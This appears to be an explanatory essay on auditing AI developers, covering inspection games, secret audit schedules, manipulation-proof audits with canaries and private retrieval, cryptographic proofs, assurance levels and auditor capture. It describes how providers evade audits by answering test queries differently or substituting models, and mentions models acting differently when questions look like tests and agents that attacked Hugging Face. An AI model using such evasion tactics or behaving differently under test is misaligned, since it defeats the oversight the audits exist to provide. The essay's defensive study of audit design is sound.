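So far the regulator has announced an audit rate and kept to it. Suppose instead that it decides, without knowing what the developer did, whether an audit is worth the money this year. To keep the arithmetic simple, let audits be accurate. Violating the rule saves the developer 10 million, the fine is 20 million, an audit costs 1 million, and catching a violation is worth 20 million to the regulator. In millions, the payoffs are:

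| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −1 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Developer violates | Developer −10, regulator 19 | Developer 10, regulator 0 |

The regulator's figures leave out the harm that an undetected violation does to the public.

Economists call this an inspection game, and neither side can settle on one choice. If developers always complied, the regulator would stop auditing to save money. If it never audited, developers would violate, and auditing would be worthwhile again. The game is in equilibrium only when each side is indifferent between its options. The developer is indifferent when the audit rate times 20 equals 10, so the regulator audits 50% of the time. The regulator is indifferent when the violation rate times 20 equals 1, so 5% of developers violate.

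If the fine doubles to 40 million, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating at an audit rate of 25%, so the regulator audits half as often. The regulator's costs and benefits haven't changed, so 5% of developers still violate. *Penalty has no impact on crime*, a 1990 paper by George Tsebelis, analyzes games of this kind.

The result depends on how much the regulator values catching a violation. If the regulator keeps the fines and values nothing else, catching a violation is worth 40 million after the increase, and the violation rate falls to 2.5%. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate.

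A regulator that can commit to an audit rate does much better. With a fine of 20 million, it announces a rate slightly above 50%, and nobody violates. It spends about 0.5 million per developer, the same as the regulator that decides case by case, and avoids the harm from the 5% who would have violated. With a fine of 40 million, it spends about half as much. But these audits never find a violation, so the regulator will be tempted to skip them, and a legislature may ask why it is paying for them.

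A government can commit to an audit policy by handing the audit decisions to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as under full commitment by giving a manager authority over tax audits and a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. It can't do as well by keeping the authority and committing to the same totals itself. For AI, a legislature could pay an agency for each audit it completes, whatever the audit finds, though the agency would then need a reason to audit carefully. Di Porto measured the loss from lacking commitment by fitting an auditing game to Italian tax data and comparing decentralised enforcement with a policy fixed in advance.

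### Announcing how hard to look

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies commitment in a case specific to AI. Privacy laws let people ask a company to delete their data, but a trained model still carries the influence of those data. Machine unlearning removes or limits that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has an incentive to do it less thoroughly.

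In the model, the company chooses a level ε, where a smaller ε means more thorough deletion. An auditor runs *m* tests, each costing *c*. In the simplest version, a test misses inadequate deletion with probability e^(−ε), so the chance that at least one test finds a problem is 1 − e^(−*m*ε). If any test finds a problem, the company is fined *p* and ordered to delete properly. The auditor values both thorough deletion and fines minus costs.

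If the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, its choice can't influence the company, so it runs only as many tests as the fines will pay for. That number is ln(*p*ε/*c*)/ε. Once ε is large enough, the number of tests falls as ε rises, because sloppy deletion is easy to detect. When more people request deletion, the company deletes less thoroughly, and the auditor may respond with fewer tests.

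Lin and colleagues call it a paradox that the auditor eventually runs fewer tests as more data must be removed, but the effect is small in their own calibration. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, their formulas show the number of tests peaking at about 7.4, when 4.5% of the data must be removed. When a quarter must be removed, the auditor runs about 7.1 tests, and the chance of detection has risen from 63% to about 72%. With low fines, the number of tests only rises. They also compare the EU, where some countries have stepped up audits, with China, whose 2025 measures call for less frequent audits, but many other differences could explain that contrast.

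Higher fines improve compliance here, unlike in the inspection game where the auditor's value for catching a violation is fixed. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete, not just whether to comply, and it deletes more thoroughly when failing an audit would cost it more. In the simulations, the gains shrink quickly as the fine rises.

If the auditor announces the number of tests, *m*, before the company acts, its own payoff is always higher than under secrecy. But an auditor that cares enough about its surplus announces fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company then deletes data less thoroughly. In simulations, disclosure raises the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%. The auditor's percentage is so large partly because its payoff under secrecy is close to zero when few people request deletion. Lin and colleagues calibrated the company's losses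 on a handwriting-recognition model with 7,850 parameters. They assume that tests are independent, that the auditor uses the best possible test method, and that it knows how much accuracy the company loses by deleting data.

### Published dates and secret dates

A regulator can announce how often it audits and still deter neglect in every reporting period, if it keeps the dates secret and the fine is large enough. Suppose it audits four of every twelve periods. If the developer knows the dates, a fine of 20 million deters neglect in those four periods, but no fine deters it in the other eight. If the dates are secret and each period has a one-in-three chance of an audit, a fine of 60 million deters neglect in all twelve.

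Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what can go wrong. A firm reports a rate between 0 and 1, where higher looks better, in each of 12 rounds. These stand for six years of six-monthly reports, the cycle that the EU's Digital Services Act sets for very large online platforms. The true rate drifts at random. In an audited round the auditor learns the true rate and flags the report if the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. The firm follows one of five strategies:

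- drift, which adds 0.05 to every report
- cherry-picking, which draws five estimates of the rate and reports the highest
- delay, which reports the figure from two rounds earlier
- attrition, which covers 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 0.05 whenever the true rate is below 0.4
- off-audit drift, which adds 0.05 only in rounds that the firm knows the auditor will skip

The auditor can use one of five policies. It can audit once, in round 5 (counting from 0), or every third round. It can draw four rounds at random and publish them. It can audit every third round and also flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Or it can escalate, auditing rounds 4 and 8 and, once it finds a gap above 0.04, every later round. The table gives the average round of the first flag over 30 runs for three of the strategies.

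| Strategy | One audit | Every third round | Random, published | Every third round, 500-case minimum | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Every policy catches plain drift, though the firm goes on misreporting between audits. Escalation catches it late but then audits every round, so only four false reports escape an audit, compared with eight under the fixed cycle of auditing every third round. Escalation does worse than the fixed cycle against off-audit drift, because the firm reports honestly in rounds 4 and 8, so the auditor sees no gap and leaves the other ten rounds unaudited.

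Attrition works because of sampling error. The auditor flags a gap larger than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases. For a rate near 0.5, the threshold is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100, so a misstatement of 0.05 exceeds the threshold only in the larger sample. With 100 cases, even if the auditor responds to the 0.05 gap by escalating to audits in eight rounds out of twelve, it never has grounds for a flag.

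Burnat and Davidson state as a lemma that, under any audit schedule fixed in advance that relies on this rule alone, a firm can get away with any misstatement between the two thresholds. It can misreport in a round the auditor skips or, if the auditor audits every round, shrink the sample. More frequent audits help only against the first tactic, and a minimum sample size helps only against the second. The minimum also has to suit the size of misstatement that matters. About 385 cases are enough to expose a gap of 0.05, but a gap of 0.02 takes about 2,400. A minimum will also flag some firms that really do have few cases.

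Cherry-picking produces gaps of varying size, so the auditor's tolerance for false alarms matters more. If the auditor lowers an honest firm's chance of a false flag from about 5% in each audit to about 5% over all four, the average first flag for a cherry-picking firm on the three-round cycle moves from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

The remedy for off-audit drift is to keep the randomly drawn audit dates secret. Burnat and Davidson tested two firms that did not know the dates. One always misreported, and the other guessed the dates and reported honestly in the rounds it guessed. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs, the first in round 1.3 on average and the second in round 2.1.

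A secret quota still has a weakness that this test doesn't cover. Once the firm has seen four audits, it knows that the remaining rounds won't be audited. With four audits in twelve rounds, there are on average 1.6 such rounds at the end. Auditing each round with an independent one-in-three chance removes this weakness, but the regulator then can't be sure how many audits it will have to pay for.

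All these results come from synthetic data. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers partly to trigger the failures they wanted to study, and did not fit them to any platform's records. The simulated firm has no profits to maximise and the auditor has no costs, so the benchmark does not solve for an equilibrium and can't show that a real firm would choose any of these strategies. The auditor also learns the true rate exactly, which no outside assessor of an AI developer can expect.

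Announcing audits in advance is less of a problem when evidence of past conduct is preserved. If a developer must keep complete logs that it can't alter, an auditor who arrives in December can still check what the developer did in March. The regulator can then publish the date of the visit and keep secret which weeks of logs it will read.

### Fewer audits over a long relationship

The best audit rate may change over the course of the relationship. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2023) studies a principal who can commit to a way of monitoring an agent and a rule for retaining the agent. The wage is fixed, the agent either works or shirks at each moment, and more precise monitoring costs more. If the principal always wants the agent to work, the best monitoring produces rare bad news at random times, and the relationship ends when the first bad news arrives. The bad news becomes rarer and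 more precise over time.

The agent's prospects improve the longer it stays, so being dismissed becomes a harsher punishment and the principal can threaten dismissal less often. A steady stream of weak signals would work less well for the principal, because the agent could track its standing and choose when to shirk.

For AI, this suggests a few thorough reviews at unpredictable times, with a developer's licence at stake, and fewer reviews for developers with long clean records. Regulators may not be willing to revoke a licence after one bad review, and the scheme is much less effective without that threat. A clean record is also less informative about a developer's next model than about its last one, which weakens the case for reducing reviews.

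Audits can also work without fines. Dai and colleagues consider a planner that repeatedly allocates one item, such as computing time, and wants to give it to whichever of several agents values it most. The agents report how much they value it and have an incentive to exaggerate. The planner can't charge them and doesn't know in advance how much each usually values the item, but after each allocation it can pay to learn the winner's true value. An agent that exaggerates loses out in later rounds.

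A planner that audits winners at a constant rate has to trade audits against bad allocations one for one. Dai and colleagues' adaptive scheme uses what has happened so far to decide when to audit. It keeps the total loss from bad allocations below a fixed limit, however long the relationship lasts, and the bound on the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the logarithmic part of the bound. The bound also grows with the cube of the number of agents, so the scheme suits small groups best.

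### Choosing which claims to check

When developers make different claims, the regulator should most often audit the claims that benefit developers most. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who report their own type to a principal, such as applicants for a benefit who state their assets. Each claim brings a payment, and the principal announces how often it will audit each claim and the penalty for a false one.

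Suppose developers classify their own models. Being regulated as low-risk is worth 30 million to a developer, as medium-risk 20 million, and as high-risk 10 million. The penalty for a false claim is 40 million. If the regulator audits half of the low-risk claims, a high-risk developer that makes one expects 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 million, the same as it would get by being honest. Medium-risk claims need an audit rate of 25%, and high-risk claims need no audits. Doubling the penalty halves both rates. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never make the principal (here, the regulator) worse off in their model.

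The audit rates should be slightly above 50% and 25%, because at exactly those rates dishonest developers lose nothing by lying. Das and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are stable, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the principal. In their two-type example, the principal's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9 when the audit rate passes 25%. A regulator that cuts audits to save money can therefore lose far more than it saves if the audit rate falls below such a threshold.

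When the number of audits is fixed, widespread lying can also sustain itself, because each false claim of low risk reduces the chance that the others are audited. Suppose 20 of the developers have low-risk models, 30 have medium-risk ones and 50 have high-risk ones. If all are honest, the rates above require about 18 audits. But if all 100 claim to be low-risk, 18 audits reach only 18% of them. A false claim then earns 30 − 0.18 × 40 = 22.8 million on average, more than any other claim could bring, so no developer that is lying gains by stopping.

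To rule this out, the regulator needs capacity for more than 25 audits, which is the number of developers times the gap between the two best claims, divided by the penalty. It must also be ready to concentrate its audits on low-risk claims when too many arrive. But if it can buy as many audits as it likes, waiting to see the claims is no better than fixed rates, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, also find that a principal who can audit only some of its agents should use targeted random audits and adjust what it allocates to keep the agents honest.

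Das and colleagues assume that audits never err and, when the audit budget is fixed, that the principal knows how many agents truly belong to each type. They also assume there are so many agents that no single report affects the overall pattern. A benefits office with many claimants comes close to meeting this last assumption, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each would know that its own claim could shift the regulator's attention.

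### When the developer moves its effort

An auditor of a single developer has to divide attention among many measures, and the developer can respond by working on whatever the auditor measures most accurately. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this problem for audits that protect the privacy of the people in the data. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that no single person's record can change them much. The auditor divides a limited privacy budget among the statistics, and a statistic with a larger share carries less noise. The auditor also has limited staff to follow up the results.

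Each measure has a visibility score, which is the share of follow-up staff it receives multiplied by how informative its statistic is. The developer sees these scores and chooses its effort to minimise the cost of that effort plus the remaining harm weighted by visibility. It therefore neglects the measures with the lowest scores.

Shifting effort toward the more visible measure can raise total harm, because effort has diminishing returns. Suppose two measures start with equal harm, and effort *m* on either one leaves a fraction e^(−*m*) of its harm and costs *m*²/2. An effort of 1 on each leaves 37% of the harm in both. If one measure is about 2.5 times as visible as the other, a developer with the same budget would put 1.2 into it and 0.75 into the other, leaving 30% and 47%. Total harm rises from 74% to 77% of one measure's initial harm. Burnat and Davidson prove that such a shift always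 worsens the auditor's objective in this symmetric case, as long as the less visible measure matters at least as much to that objective. With other costs and weights, the shift can help or hurt.

An auditor can reduce harm by looking hardest where harm matters most. In one example with three measures, society cares three times as much about harm on one of them as on either of the others. If the auditor splits its staff and privacy budget equally, the developer works equally on all three measures, and the weighted harm is 4.19. If the auditor gives the important measure 60% of the staff and 80% of the privacy budget, the developer doubles its effort there and almost abandons the other two, and the weighted harm falls to 3.97.

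Burnat and Davidson report a larger improvement, about 17%, because their objective discounts harm that the audit can detect. The weighted harm itself falls by only 5%, and the unweighted total rises by 3%.

Auditing each measure in proportion to its initial harm isn't always best. If two measures are equally harmful but one yields clear statistics with little privacy budget, the next unit of budget is more useful for the other. Burnat and Davidson's algorithm, which anticipates the developer's response, improves their objective by 13–20% in simulations compared with dividing attention by social importance. The simulations assume that the developer knows the allocation, responds perfectly and can't tamper with the statistics. Whether real developers respond to announced audit priorities is untested.

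Random audits could reduce harm further. Suppose the auditor commits to choosing one of the three measures at random after the developer has done its work, and to using its whole staff and privacy budget on that measure. In the same model, each measure's expected visibility rises from 0.21 under the equal split to 0.32, because the staff and the precise statistic are now used on the same measure. The developer works harder on all three, and the weighted harm falls to 3.90, lower than under the targeted allocation. However, the auditor learns nothing that year about the two measures it didn't choose.

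## Getting truthful answers from the system under audit

A well-timed audit of the right measure still fails if the developer can tell the auditor's queries from ordinary ones and answers them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisements.

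Most research on this problem concerns classifiers, models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor usually measures the difference between two groups' approval rates, known as the demographic parity gap. Similar arithmetic applies to other yes-or-no measures, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows their approval rates to differ by at most 0.10. The model approves 61% of the first group and 50% of the second, a gap of 0.11. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by 0.005, so if the provider turns two rejections in the second group into approvals, the gap falls to 0.10 and the model passes. In general, the provider must change at least as many answers as the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit,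 multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If the second group had only 40 applications, one change would be enough.

The auditor can plant canaries, which are questions whose ordinary answers it already knows, for instance because it has put them to the public service. Suppose the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, the auditor plants *k* canaries, and each canary goes unrecognised with probability *q*. The chance that the provider changes at least one canary, and so gets caught, is

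1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. If falsifying the audit saves the provider 10 million dollars and honest providers never fail the check, the fine must be about 500 million dollars to deter it. Fifty canaries raise the chance to 18% and lower the fine to about 55 million. By this formula, a 95% chance would take about 750 canaries, more than the number of questions in the audit.

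### Why cleverer questions do not help

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows when an auditor gains nothing by choosing each question based on earlier answers. In this setting, the provider tells the auditor what kind of model it uses and answers the auditor's questions. It may then switch to another model of the same kind, as long as the new one gives the same answers to those questions. A provider that recognises audit questions can get the same result without switching models, by giving special answers to those questions alone.

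The auditor therefore wants to know how much the gap could differ between two models that both fit the answers it received. This range is at most 2, because the gap itself lies between −1 and 1. If the provider's kind of model can produce any pattern of answers whatsoever, the range is

2 − (share of group 1 that the auditor asked about) − (share of group 2 that the auditor asked about).

If the auditor asks about 10% of each group, the range is 1.8, regardless of which cases it picks or what the answers are. With such a flexible model, the answer for one applicant doesn't constrain the answer for any other. A random draw with the same number from each group therefore gives as strong a guarantee as any other strategy. To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of all possible cases.

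How far this applies depends on capacity, meaning how many different patterns of answers a kind of model can fit. Godinot and colleagues give the example of a model that memorises the answers for some of 1,000 cases and answers no to the rest. With 100 questions, the best choice of questions beats a random one when the memory is small, but the advantage disappears once the model can memorise more than about 70% of the cases. For models that can fit any answers on a limited audit set and still predict accurately elsewhere, they prove only a lower bound on the range, which is weaker than proving that random questions are best.

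Their experiments used data on 395 students' exam results, 6,172 defendants' reoffending and 22,268 adults' incomes. They trained a total of 500 configurations of linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small trees), and audited 10% of the cases in each dataset. They measured capacity by how well a configuration could fit random labels. The range grew with capacity and came close to 2 on the student and income data. On the reoffending data, no configuration fitted random labels well, and the effect was smaller.

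The configurations that predicted new cases best mostly had low capacity, so a provider that chooses its model for accuracy alone is fairly easy to audit. But a provider that wants to evade the audit can choose the most manipulable configuration in the same family. Doing so reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except for trees and linear models on the student data. Large language models can memorise long passages of text, so they are probably closer to the worst case, though the experiments did not include any.

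### Hiding which questions count

The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues prevents the provider from tailoring its answers to the auditor's sample. It works as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a candidate set of 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table. The digest does not reveal the answers, but the auditor can use it to detect any later change to the table.
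3. The auditor draws 400 applications at random, including a few canaries, and fetches their answers by a technique called private information retrieval. For each application it sends an encrypted vector that marks a position in the table. The provider multiplies the table by the vector, which it cannot read, and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The provider does not learn which answers the auditor took, and the auditor does not learn the other 1,600.
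4. The auditor computes the gap on its 400 answers and checks the canaries.

The provider must now change answers throughout the candidate set. The main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*\_min)) × *N*\_min,

where *n*\_min and *N*\_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the candidate set. The formula applies only if the permitted gap is at least as large as the square root. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is 0.21 in this example, but the permitted gap is only 0.10. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider removes its whole gap, which here takes 0.11 × 1,000 = 110 changes among the 2,000 answers. Five canaries then catch the provider with a probability of 20%, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

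But the provider does not need to remove the whole gap. If approval rates are near 50%, the gap in a random sample of 400 applications has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A provider that changes nothing therefore passes about 41% of the time, because the sample is too small to reliably distinguish a gap of 0.11 from one of 0.10. A more exact calculation gives about 84 changes for a 95% chance of passing, and the canaries catch 16% of providers that make that many. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing needs to change only 10 answers, the same proportion as two in 400, which brings its risk of being caught back to 2%. Hiding the questions therefore helps most when the sample is large enough to measure the gap precisely.

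Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to credit-card, reoffending and hate-speech data, assuming a provider wants to hide half of its gap. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90% for race in the reoffending data, from 20% to 36% for gender in the credit-card data, and only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the hate-speech data, where the smaller group makes up 8% of cases. In all seven comparisons, the square root again exceeds the permitted gap, so the higher figures are for a provider that removes its whole gap instead of half. Removing the whole gap doubles the proportion of changed answers, which accounts for most of the improvement.

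Retrieval is fast. A table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond per retrieval after some preparation, and a table of 8 gibibytes takes 3.6 seconds. The provider also has to run its model on the whole candidate set, which in the example is five times as many cases as the auditor uses.

The protocol works less well for generative models. The theorem extends to any measure on which one changed answer has a limited effect, so an auditor could grade stored replies and compute a refusal rate. But the provider knows that the whole candidate set is for an audit and could produce every reply with a more cautious version of its model. Canaries detect this less reliably, because a language model may word its replies differently each time. The auditor would have to compare how often the model refuses in the audit and in ordinary use, which takes many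 more queries. A tester who adapts each prompt to the last reply cannot work from a table of stored answers.

A stronger design would let the auditor encrypt its own questions so that the model could answer them without the provider reading them. Running a neural network on encrypted data takes many calculations, and Godinot and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive in practice for now. Encryption would also not help if the model itself behaves differently when a question looks like a test.

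### What the alternatives assume

Other designs replace or supplement hidden questions, and each relies on something different:

| Design | What the auditor relies on | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Known true answers | Secret, correct answers, and an honest model that is close to them | The replies are too inaccurate to come from an honest model |
| Checks on the public service | A reference copy of the claimed model, and queries that look ordinary | Customers receive the claimed model |
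| Cryptographic proof | Sound cryptography and the developer's cooperation | A fixed set of weights produced a particular result |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and physical security | An approved program ran on the inputs |
| Weights, logs and staff | Complete records, and staff who speak freely | How the developer built, tested and used its models |

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor that has its own labelled data. The auditor flags a provider whose answers differ from the correct ones by more than a set tolerance. If the provider knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always give answers that are both plausible and fair, so the auditor must keep its data private.

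Suppose the auditor tolerates errors in 5% of 400 cases, and the provider changes eight correct answers to hide a gap of 0.04. This raises the error rate by two percentage points, so the auditor catches a provider whose model was already wrong in 4% of cases but passes one whose model was wrong in 2%. A more accurate model therefore leaves more room for manipulation under the same tolerance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest provider always falls within the tolerance, so their test has no false alarms, but a real auditor would have to estimate the right tolerance. Independent true answers are also harder to find for many safety questions, such as how a model would respond to an unusual instruction.

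Auditors check the public service for a different deception, in which the provider shows them one model and sells another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways to do this, including sending a random share of requests to another model and serving the advertised model only for benchmark questions. An outsider usually sees only the service's text output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods need more than that, either internal data or a provider that reports honestly.

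*API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text of replies. It scores each reply by how likely the claimed model is to produce it, allowing for the randomness setting that the provider may have chosen. It then counts the replies that remain unusual and compares the count with a threshold set using replies that the auditor generates. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses from commercial services. The method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider sent a tenth of requests to another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

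With those two rates, a fine of about 16 million would deter a substitution that saves 10 million. But the auditor needs its own copy of the claimed model, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes the weights. The test also covers only models that the public can use, not those the developer runs internally.

### Proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic commitment can stop a provider from switching models. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider first publishes a short code that commits it to its model's weights without revealing them, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. The provider uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the committed model's score on those texts, so the auditor can verify the score without seeing the weights. For the operations benchmarked, producing a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.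 Verification took under half a second. The time needed does not depend on how long training took, because the proof covers the score and not the training process.

The auditor still has to know that customers get the committed model. *NanoZK* (2026) produces proofs, one layer at a time, that a given model computed a given output, and is meant for uses where a proof may take minutes. That is too slow for every chatbot reply, but a regulator could require proofs for a random sample. If the same commitment covers the audit and the sampled replies, a provider that switches models risks exposure. The auditor can then also learn about one fixed model from a random sample of questions, because the provider no longer has the freedom to switch that made clever questioning futile.

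These proofs do not show that the model is safe, or that the software around it is the same. Changes to the instructions, filters or tools attached to a model can alter its behaviour even when the weights stay fixed.

A faster option is to use secure hardware, where a protected area of a chip can run a test without showing the developer the questions or the auditor the weights. OpenMined, which builds software for this purpose, has tested the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the pilot used only small systems that were not in production. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

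### Looking inside the developer

Even a proof about a deployed model leaves out much of what a developer does. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about one component but misleading about the company. An auditor may approve the main product while a special version for one customer has weaker safeguards. Or the auditor may examine a well-protected public interface while the stored weights are easy to steal.

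Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about timing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that they use this access to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors and stands to benefit from such arrangements, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about internal use.

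Anthropic has said its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs put METR's team at six people and said they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Zvi thinks OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are valuable but fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

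Access does not guarantee truth, because an auditor gets only what the developer recorded in its logs and what employees were willing to say in interviews. But access makes a lie harder to sustain, because the developer has to keep many more things consistent, including documents it wrote before it knew what the auditor would ask.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know which of these checks the auditor made. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them:

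| Level and estimated cost | What the auditor examines | What it might conclude | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: $300,000–600,000 | One system over several weeks, through an interface to several versions with safety filters on or off, plus selected documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems, and practice that differs from the documents |
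| AAL-2, moderate: $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practice over months, with some access to model internals, logs, training data and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs, and problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high: several million dollars a year | All relevant systems and decisions over several years, with full access to models and records of computing use | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
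| AAL-4, very high: several million dollars a year | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The developer complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new evasion methods and unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could mean, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not yet assign the two highest levels to any group of developers, because in January 2026 AAL-3 looked at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought early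 investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The first two levels are a weak defence against a developer that deliberately gives auditors special answers. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the audited model matches the deployed one, which would expose a simple substitution, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect audits to detect most concealment.

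As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and made one-off assessments. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The embedded evaluations of late 2026 give evaluators more access to staff and internal records, but that access alone does not meet AAL-2, which also requires reproducing some of the developer's tests and confirming which model it deploys.

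At any level, a developer may refuse to show something. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a developer refuses without adequate justification, in line with financial auditing standards. In the running example, an audit produces an adverse finding for 60% of developers that skipped the safety programme, and the fine is 20 million. These developers would refuse the audit and pay nothing if refusal had no consequences. If refusal counts as an adverse finding, it costs them 20 million for certain, while opening their records costs 12 million on average.

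## Paying and checking the auditors

In the running example, an audit catches 60% of developers that skipped the safety programme and wrongly accuses 10% of those that ran it. These rates assume that the auditor works hard and reports what it finds. But the auditor is also an agent, with hidden effort and a reason to please its client, and the developer's incentives depend on its report.

### What an auditor gains by going easy

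Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor $1 million more than a superficial one. If audits and fines are working, developers comply, so a thorough auditor reports a problem only when it raises a false alarm, in about 10% of audits. An auditor that read nothing could produce reports that look the same by reporting a problem in a random 10% of audits. By the enforceability condition set out earlier, no payment based on the reports alone can therefore make a thorough audit worthwhile for the auditor.

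An auditor that finds a problem may still leave it out of its report. Suppose each audit earns the auditor a profit of $0.5 million a year, the developer renews the contract only after a clean report, and the auditor values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. An honest adverse finding then costs the auditor future profits worth $4.5 million today. If a second inspector rechecks one audit in five and always exposes a suppressed finding, the penalty for suppression has to be at least $22.5 million to deter it. Economists call it capture when an auditor or regulator comes to serve the party it is supposed to check, and fear of losing a client is enough to cause it, even without a bribe.

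Collusion is a deal between the auditor and the developer, and it takes more to deter. Once the auditor has found that the developer skipped the programme, hiding the finding saves the developer a fine of 20 million unless a recheck exposes it. If one audit in five is rechecked, the extra penalty for collusion must be at least 80 million. It doesn't matter which of the two pays it, because the bribe will adjust. Few audit firms could pay 80 million, so in practice most of the penalty would have to fall on the developer.

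### Testing auditors with known violations

Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* proposes a way to motivate auditors who might otherwise not check. The principal occasionally and secretly asks the worker to break the rule, and rewards the auditor for reporting it. The principal then knows what the auditor should report in those cases, and an auditor who doesn't check can't tell which cases they are.

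Suppose the regulator plants a violation in one audit out of twenty, and a thorough auditor finds it 60% of the time. The regulator pays a bonus of 40 million for finding a planted violation and charges the auditor about 2.1 million for an adverse finding that proves unfounded. An auditor that always reports a clean result gets nothing. One that always reports a violation earns an average of 2 million in bonuses and loses the same amount in charges. A thorough auditor earns an average of 1.2 million in bonuses and pays 0.2 million for false alarms. The remaining 1 million just covers the extra cost of being thorough, so slightly larger payments make thoroughness the best choice.

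Planting violations more often reduces the payments needed. If the regulator plants violations in one audit in four, a bonus of 8 million and a charge of about 2.7 million are enough. But the regulator must then stage five times as many violations, and each has to be harmless and still look real.

The developer and the auditor can collude if the developer knows about the planted violation. A developer that has agreed to hide a fake gap in its logs could tell the auditor where to look in exchange for half of the 40 million. The regulator would do better to plant the violation without telling the people who deal with the auditor, for example by altering a copy of the logs before the auditor receives it.

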